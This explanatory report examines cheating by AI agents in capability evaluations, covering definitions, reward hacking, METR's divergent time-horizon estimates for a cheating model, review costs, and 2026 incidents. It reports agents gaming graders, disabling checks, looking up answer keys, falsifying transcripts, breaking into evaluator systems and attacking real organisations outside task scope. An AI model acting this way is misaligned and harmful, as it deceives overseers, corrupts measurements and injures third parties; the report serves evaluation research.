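# Cheating in AI evaluations: what it does to the evaluators' own work and how suspect results can be checked

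## What counts as cheating in an AI evaluation, and why do evaluators depend on honest work?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and so do outside organisations. These include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and an independent non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR is best known for estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Evaluation results help people judge how dangerous a model might be and decide whether to release it and what to use it for.

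Many evaluations now test agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to work through a task in many steps. Tools let evaluators test realistic work, like repairing software. They also let the model reach the goal in ways the test's designers meant to rule out, such as finding the answer key or exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Evaluators call this cheating, and AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

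### The parts of a task

Capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises are a good example. They come from competitions in which human hackers break into a vulnerable system, or search its files, to find a secret string of characters called the flag. Cybench is a public benchmark (a standard set of tasks) made up of 40 such exercises. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes running a model on Cybench.

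The instructions told the model that it would be solving cybersecurity tasks and did not mention an evaluation. The model worked in a sandbox, a computer system isolated so that it could do no harm outside. It could use a command line and the programming language Python through a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. In each run, meaning one attempt by one model at one task, the model could process up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words), with no limit on time or on the number of actions. There were ten runs at each of the 40 exercises, 400 in total.

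Every run produces a transcript, a full record of the model's messages, actions and written reasoning, called its chain of thought. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. Here the grader was a program that compared the submitted string with the correct flag, and the model could submit unlimited guesses. The score is the share of runs that passed.

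The evaluators want to measure hacking skill, but this grader checks only whether the model has the flag. That check works as long as hacking is the only way to get the flag. CAISI discovered that in one Cybench exercise, someone had accidentally left the flag in a configuration file, where agents had found it.

### Three definitions

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that a model takes to reach its goal through a shortcut or workaround the task should not permit. Scope matters a great deal in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model's task is to hack, but only a particular target. A model that attacks the machine it is running on has gone out of scope even if the attack gains it nothing. AISI uses the word without necessarily implying that the model meant to deceive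 anyone.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by CAISI in November 2025, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A measurement is valid if it measures what the evaluator claims it does. On this view, a solution can be cheating even if no written rule forbade it, because the evaluator's intent decides what counts. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explicitly sets aside what the model understood or should have understood. Part of the reason for relying on the evaluator's intent is fairness between models. If one model uses a loophole and another keeps to the spirit of the instructions, the comparison penalises the one that behaved better.

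METR's definition is the most practical. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as improving performance by "exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by adopting strategies disallowed by the ...". METR's standard method marks cheating attempts as failures, so the definition directly affects the score.

The definitions from CAISI, AISI and METR agree on blatant cases but differ when the rules don't cover the behavior or the attempt fails. Suppose a model looks up a published walkthrough of a capture-the-flag exercise and copies the flag, and the instructions don't mention the internet. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's instructions for Cybench once had this gap. The model has still cheated under CAISI's definition. Under AISI's, it depends on whether the lookup was out of scope, and under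 METR's, on whether it counts as a bug or a disallowed strategy, which someone should have settled beforehand.

Rules can also be too broad. On another benchmark, CAISI had forbidden models from looking up "any additional information" about a software vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the vulnerable program's source code perfectly reasonable, as human researchers would do the same. It rewrote the rule to allow the source code and forbid published analyses and attack code. Banning legitimate methods makes the measurement less accurate too, because the model may look less capable than it would be in practice.

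Failed attempts to get the answers are harder to classify. In one programming task that METR used, agents often wrongly assumed that they could access stored answers, and wrote code to read them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR counted this as misconduct because it looked like a habit from training, but conceded that reaching for answers that don't exist might not really be cheating. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses a different rule. It tells an AI judge that a failed attempt to retrieve the answer is not itself an answer, so the judge must look at what the agent did next. An agent that obtained the reference solution fails, even if it rewrote the solution in its own words and also did real work.

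Intent can also be hard to determine. METR left one task out of its 2025 counts because models kept using forbidden operations and METR could not tell whether they were doing so as a strategy or had forgotten the instruction.

These choices affect any published cheating rate. AISI's analysis counts attempts to cheat, whereas Hamin and Edelman's percentages cover only runs that passed because of cheating, so the figures can't be compared directly. The wording of the task also affects the rate. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat, added either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the model's own work to its prompts. Such reminders could cut cheating substantially, but not reliably, and one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a higher cheating score with the own-work reminder than without it. An evaluation that spells out its prohibitions may therefore underestimate how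 often a model cheats in ordinary use, where people mostly don't say that they expect honest work.

CAISI's definition seems the most useful for interpreting a score, because a loophole inflates the result whether or not a rule forbids it. AISI's is better for judging how a model might behave with access to real systems, where a failed break-in still matters. Together, the three definitions cover any route to a task's goal that the rules forbid or that keeps the task from measuring what it is meant to measure, with or without intent to deceive.

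### Two kinds of cheating

Hamin and Edelman sort the cases they found into two kinds. One is solution contamination, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer. For example, while working on a Cybench exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5 searched the web, found a write-up of the exercise from the original competition, and submitted the flag it contained.

In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the scoring. CAISI describes a case in which o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, was asked to fix a bug that made one of a program's internal checks fail. The model disabled the check instead, and the grader's tests passed with the bug still there.

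A copied flag is still correct, but it doesn't show that the model had the skill to find it. Disabling a check is worse for anyone who intends to use the work, because it gives defective software a passing grade.

### What is not cheating

A surprising solution may be legitimate. Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written because it had found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had foreseen. Using the internet in a capture-the-flag exercise is often innocent too. CAISI saw agents install software packages, read documentation and consult a public database of factorised numbers for cryptography problems, all of which a human competitor might do. METR found that even when a program can check the result, it often takes specialist knowledge to tell whether a high score reflects "a clever optimization or a brittle hack", and expects this to get harder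 as models improve.

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, scores lower than it could, which distorts the result in the opposite direction from cheating. METR (2025) treats sandbagging as a threat to evaluations in its own right, and labelled examples of both sandbagging and cheating in MALT, a collection of transcripts it built to test automated detectors.

Leakage of test questions into training data is easy to confuse with solution contamination, partly because people often call both "contamination". Leakage happens before the test begins, and the model may then answer from memory without taking any improper action. Solution contamination happens during the run, so, as CAISI points out, it can affect even a benchmark written after the model's release, when leakage is impossible.

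Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Even a trivial cue can reveal the test. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark whose error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which its users discovered only later. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, such cues can change a model's behaviour and are unlikely to occur in real use, so the test result may not carry over. A model can be aware of the test and still work honestly, but awareness can also lead to cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and then looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen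 failed ones.

### Where the habit comes from

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, a developer who wants working code may score attempts by whether they pass tests, and training then also reinforces attempts that pass by fooling the tests. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure stands for. Rogero's early examples include a boat in a video game that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Strictly speaking, as METR notes, a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score. METR's explanation is that the model learned to cheat in training, and that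 evaluations resemble training closely enough for the habit to carry over.

### Two ways of depending on AI output

In an ordinary evaluation, evaluators use a model's output to learn what the model can do. If it passes a test, they infer that it has the skill being tested. This inference assumes, usually without saying so, that a model without the skill would have failed. Cheating makes that assumption false. If a model copied a flag from a walkthrough, its pass is evidence that it can search the web, but it is almost no evidence of how the model would perform against a network that nobody has written about, which is what a government asking about cyberattacks wants to know.

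Evaluators also increasingly rely on AI output in their own work. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several language models, called LLM monitors, read transcripts and flag suspected cheating, because there were too many transcripts for people to read them all. Language models also grade tasks that have no answer a simple program could check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare these grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance also allows evaluators to use a language model to revise the wording of test prompts.

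Research is the largest of these uses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies. It also found that they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. The agent had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks.

When evaluators use an AI system as an instrument, the doubtful inference is instead that the system did the work because it reported a result. For example, they conclude that a monitor read a transcript properly because it reported that the transcript was clean, or that an agent ran an experiment because it handed in an analysis. Nobody is testing the monitor or the agent in these cases, so there may be no grader or answer key to check the report. If the work was not honest, the error enters the evaluators' findings about some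 other model, or the safety advice they base on those findings.

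## What does a test score mean once the model has cheated?

In June 2026 METR produced three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It used the same batch of runs for all three and changed only how it treated the runs in which Sol had cheated. METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

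The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is the difference between a model that can do a seven-week project and one that can do a long day's work. Sol's behaviour explains part of the gap. The rest comes from the way METR calculates time horizons, which magnifies small differences in how the longest tasks are scored.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a type of average that one very slow person affects less than they would the ordinary mean. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using only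 examples as a guide, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

The model then attempts each task several times, and METR reduces every run to a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a passing threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, a run passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

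Each task now has a human time and a pass rate. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model passes a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses the h and β that make the curve fit the observed pass rates as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.

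β sets how steeply the curve falls. If β is 1 (with natural logarithms), a model with a 10-hour horizon passes 80% of 2.5-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, it passes 67% and 33%. A shallow curve is a problem for anyone trying to find where it crosses 50%, because moving the curve up slightly moves the crossing a long way to the right.

METR also calculates a 95% confidence interval for h by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time, and measuring how much h varies. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and how the runs went, but not for doubt about whether a pass should have counted.

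Sol was tested on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR (2026) introduced in January. METR expected 31 of the suite's 228 tasks to take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's page of time horizon estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

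The method is difficult to apply because it needs tasks the model fails, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Failures on long tasks set the upper limit of the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the estimate for it was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Even without cheating, estimates near the top of the suite are fragile, because it has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, and it fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks, on which the model's high scores seemed legitimate. METR also tried replacing the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with passes. Although this strictly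 improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without those failures on short tasks.

### What happened with Sol

METR usually runs the model six times on each task. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff then flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide how to score them. METR says the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

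METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks may have affected this rate, as with other cheating rates.

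Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is nearly six years of full-time work. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

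The scoring rule mattered far more than METR's other choices. When METR fitted a range of reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of only about 1.5. The choice of rule made the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours, which is about 4.6 doublings. METR had estimated that horizons were doubling every 131 days based on models since 2023, or every 89 days based only on those since 2024. At those rates, 4.6 doublings take between 13 and 20 months.

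The gap seems to have been much smaller for an earlier OpenAI model. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 has a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the gamed runs counted. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the numbers need some caution, but if they are right, counting the gamed runs slightly more than doubled the horizon.

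### What each scoring rule assumes

Evaluators want to know whether the model could have passed without cheating. They can't tell from a run in which it cheated, so however they score that run, they have to assume an answer.

If METR counts a cheating run as a failure, it is assuming that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. A good argument for this rule is that the model had a chance to demonstrate the skill and didn't. But a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have completed anyway, and the rule then makes it look less capable than it is. Underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake in a safety evaluation, because people may then release it with fewer safeguards than it needs.

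When a model cheats, counting the run as a success credits it with a skill it didn't show, and a time horizon is supposed to measure skill at the tasks themselves. One argument for counting the run anyway is that results are what matter, and a model clever enough to break the test is clever enough to worry about. That may be right about some risks, such as a model breaking out of the systems meant to contain it.

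Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have passed them at the same rate as the runs it did honestly. That would be reasonable if cheating happened at random. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding removes the runs that were likely to fail and keeps the ones that were going well. In Sol's case, discarding runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative in the suite.

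A made-up example shows how the three rules work. Suppose a model passes 70% of its runs on 8-hour tasks and never cheats on them. On 32-hour tasks, it passes honestly in 20% of runs, cheats in 40% and fails in 40%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can draw a straight line between the two pass rates, with time on a logarithmic scale, and find where it crosses 50%.

If cheating counts as failure, the pass rate falls from 70% at 8 hours to 20% at 32 hours, a drop of 50 points over two doublings of task length. It reaches 50% after 0.8 of a doubling, which is 8 × 2^0.8, or about 14 hours. If the cheating runs are discarded, 20 of every 60 remaining runs at 32 hours are honest passes, a rate of 33%, and the line crosses 50% at about 17 hours. If cheating counts as success, the pass rate at 32 hours is 60%, and the line never reaches 50% within the range of the tasks. Extending the line beyond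 the data would put the horizon at 128 hours, four times the length of the longest task.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Pass rate on 32-hour tasks (example) | 50% horizon (example) | METR's estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 20% | about 14 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 33% | about 17 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 60% | no crossing within the range | over 270 hours |

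In this example, the estimated horizon also depends on how much of the cheating reviewers catch. If they miss half of the cheating runs and count them as honest passes, the horizon rises from 14 to 20 hours under the failure rule and from 17 to 32 hours under the discard rule. The increase is larger under the discard rule because the missed runs add passes while the caught runs are removed from the total. The failure rule, which is METR's standard, is therefore less sensitive to missed cheating, but it still overestimates the horizon whenever some cheating goes undetected.

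Under the failure rule, Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours is narrower than the 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, although METR trusted Sol's result less. This is probably because each cheating run scored as a failure gives the curve another failure on a long task, and the fit needs such failures to produce a definite number. The interval is narrower because the calculation treats METR's assumption about those runs as data.

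### Why cheating gathers on long, hard tasks

All this would matter less if models cheated equally on short and long tasks. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 suggests that cheating can be common on difficult tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

One likely reason is that a model can solve easy problems without cheating. Once it solves a ten-minute problem, the run ends. On a 20-hour problem, its first few approaches may fail, and after each failure it might try to pass the tests by cheating instead.

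Long runs also give a model more opportunities to cheat. If a model has a 1% chance of trying something illegitimate at each step, its chance of cheating at least once is about 10% over 10 steps and about 87% over 200, even though it is no more inclined to cheat at any given step.

Flaws in the tasks may be part of the problem. A long task has more files, more tests and a more complicated scoring program, so its designers have more chances to make mistakes. People who attempt a task can find these mistakes, but few people have completed the long ones. When METR revised its suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to reward-hack. The 80% figure comes from an early version of MirrorCode, so some of it may reflect loopholes that a later version would close.

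The fairest scoring rule depends on why models cheat. Counting a cheating run as a failure is roughly correct if models cheat because they are stuck, but it underestimates them if they cheat out of habit, since some of those runs would have succeeded honestly. METR found in 2025 that agents looked for stored answers that didn't exist, which points towards habit in at least one task. Both probably happen, and a single rule for all cheating runs can't distinguish them.

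Either way, cheating does the most damage on the longest tasks, where METR has the least data. Fewer than one in seven tasks in the suite were eight hours or longer, and the upper end of the estimate depends on them.

### What METR concluded about Sol

METR still believed that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not think that Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks.

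This conclusion relied on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared with METR, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but neither is as good as a working test. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and other benchmarks can have loopholes too. METR can use the trend to estimate what a typical new model can do, but the trend would be least helpful if Sol really had been a large jump, as the higher estimates suggested it might be.

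OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, but that concerns the separate question of whether OpenAI would notice worse conduct.

Later evidence from real work supports METR's decision to reject the highest figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October, months after Sol's evaluation, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a model that could already do half of all seven-week projects in June.

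They don't confirm the 11.3 hours either, since success at OpenAI was below 50% on much shorter tasks. Real work is messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that METR-style benchmarks overestimate the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google, by factors of 33 and 41 respectively. He made his own adjustments to the OpenAI data, so the ratios are uncertain. But the gap is large enough that even a time horizon measured without any cheating would be a poor guide to how long a model can work unsupervised in a company.

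### Is it enough to report the range?

An evaluator could avoid choosing a rule by publishing the results under all of them, as METR did for Sol. This is useful because readers can see that the measurement depends on a judgement, and anyone who disagrees with METR's standard rule can use the alternative figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so Sol would have looked unremarkable if METR had published only that figure.

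Sometimes a range is also enough to make a decision. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 8 hours. All three estimates for Sol are above that, so the developer could act without settling how to score the cheating. If the threshold were 40 hours, Sol would be well below it under the standard rule and above it under the other two, so the developer would learn only that METR couldn't say whether Sol had passed it.

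The ends of the range are also less certain than they look. If METR caught every instance of cheating, counting them all as failures would give the lowest plausible pass rate for honest work, and counting them all as successes would give the highest. If METR missed some, the lower limit is too high, because the model got credit for passes it didn't earn. The upper figure of 270 hours is a projection from a curve fitted to tasks of 30 hours or less, and a slightly different curve could give a very different number. The three estimates also have their own confidence intervals, which the range "11 to 270 hours" leaves out.

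A better report would give the share of runs behind the estimates that passed honestly, cheated or failed in each band of task lengths. In the made-up example, "20% passed, 40% cheated, 40% failed" is more informative than any of the three horizons. Readers can see where the uncertainty is, and they can apply a different rule or adjust the results downward for missed cheating. But to find out what the model would have done without the shortcut, the evaluator has to fix the loophole and run the task again.

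### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite contains tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one. It also has more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models design evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

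Longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the old suite's range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The old suite could not have supported that claim because it had no tasks over 30 hours. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between METR's two January estimates of 89 and 131 days. It is about half the seven months in Kwa and colleagues' original paper.

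The figures for how long humans take on very long tasks are still a weak point. On the old suite, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. An error that size could make a 40-hour task look like a 10-hour one.

Cheating also complicates the doubling time in a way that most other errors don't. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction. If every horizon is twice what it should be, the doubling time stays the same. Cheating rates differ from model to model, so their effects don't cancel. If newer models cheat more, progress looks slower when cheating counts as failure than when it counts as success.

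The figures for GPT-5.4 and Sol show how large the effect could be. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public chart in April and published its evaluation of Sol in June. Under the standard rule, the horizon rose from 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 to 11.3 hours for Sol, about one doubling. If Smith's figures for GPT-5.4 are right, the horizon with cheating counted as success rose from 13 hours to more than 270, over four doublings.

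Comparing Sol with Astra requires the same caution. A rise from 11.3 hours to 40 would take about six and a half months at the new doubling time, but METR's two reports are less than five months apart. Astra may have been a bigger advance than usual, or METR's standard rule may have underestimated Sol. The change of suite could also explain the gap, since the previous change raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% with no change to the model. The difference could also be noise, since 40 hours is at the upper end of Sol's original interval.

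## What else does cheating cost the organisations that run the tests?

METR couldn't publish any estimate for Sol until people had reviewed the suspicious runs and decided how to score them. This kind of checking is the most common extra work that cheating creates for evaluators. They have to do it even when a model has worked honestly, because they can't know that without looking.

### The time it takes to check

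AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, to check that cheating hasn't inflated the result. To the best of its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in the results it has reported. AISI says the extra checking slows down its work, but it doesn't say how many hours, how many staff or how much money it takes. No evaluator seems to have published figures for the routine review of an evaluation, as METR's figure of one to two weeks covers the whole process.

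The Cybench test described earlier produced 400 transcripts. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, reading them all would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, for one model on one fairly small benchmark. Fifteen minutes might be enough for a short exercise, but in the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

The best public numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined one serious incident at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model access from the company to examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than a million entries from a message board that the agents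 had set up. Ignoring the message board, that is about $300 per transcript.

Even with that budget, the investigators couldn't read most of the material themselves. AI agents did most of the reading, produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Checking an ordinary evaluation must cost far less, but that cost will also grow as runs get longer and evaluators launch more of them.

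Short release schedules make all this harder. Results are most useful before a developer releases a model, so the evaluator's deadline is the release date. Suppose running the tasks takes a week and reviewing the transcripts takes another. An evaluator with three weeks of access to the model has a week left to repair and rerun any task with a loophole, but one with ten days can't finish the review. It then has to run fewer tasks, read fewer transcripts, or report after the model is out. Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, because rerunning a faulty task still takes time and access to the model.

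AISI expects the pressure to increase. It warns that outside evaluators may struggle to do the checking that a high-confidence result requires if AI capabilities keep advancing quickly and developers deploy models faster.

### Attacks on the evaluator's own systems

AISI accidentally misconfigured a task in one of its cybersecurity evaluations, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually it wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This triggered a security alert. The model did no damage and no information leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less well-built infrastructure. AISI has since tightened its security further.

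A successful break-in could have done much more harm than one false pass. Evaluation infrastructure may hold the answers to other tasks, records of other models' runs and a way to use unreleased models. AISI had a security team to notice the alert, but a small research group running the same kind of test may not.

Agents can also tamper with the records of a test. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, so that the transcript showed one action while the agent carried out another. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials aimed at an automated grader, not at people. But people use the same transcripts to find out whether a model cheated, so after an attack like this, evaluators have to establish that the transcripts are genuine before interpreting them.

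### Harm to people outside the test

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that AI agents had attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, as did AISI on 4 August.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran the test 122 times with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all activity within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world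 harm.

The agents went outside the challenge's scope to try to solve it. This counts as cheating under AISI's definition, although the instructions had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its scope.

OpenAI's agents did more damage. In early July the company ran tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a specific weakness in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took control of servers there and obtained some private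 data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Many agents couldn't have used it, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. The agents hoped that records of other runs would help them fool the grader.

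Both accounts describe cheating, but in the later one it was mostly an attempt to game the grader. The later account is more convincing, even though the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, but it agrees that many agents kept going after they had the correct flag because of concerns about the grader. Those concerns were misplaced, since OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag and the attack could not have raised their scores.

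Anthropic's cases are harder to call cheating. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises from an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

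In one exercise, the made-up target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the system was real. These models weren't looking for an answer key or trying to fool the grader. They were hacking to find the flag, as instructed, and nobody had told them which machines were off limits.

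Claude Mythos 5 came closer to cheating. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. Early in the run it had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

### Finding and telling the people affected

An evaluator whose agents have attacked someone has to work out who was affected, tell them, and help repair the damage. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins and would probably not have found out if Anthropic hadn't searched for them.

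Organisations don't always disclose incidents so readily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had chosen not to disclose until Reuters made it public. Evaluators may also face legal consequences. Prosecutors in many countries can decline a case, but an evaluator can't count on that. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of a security company, went too far when he argued in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint, and must indict if an offence looks plausible.

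Organisations need to tell victims quickly, but a quick investigation is more likely to be wrong. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search its transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose soon, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found no other case as serious.

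Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September it said it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they were reckless.

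Other evaluators have also had to search their records. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. AISI is auditing its past evaluations.

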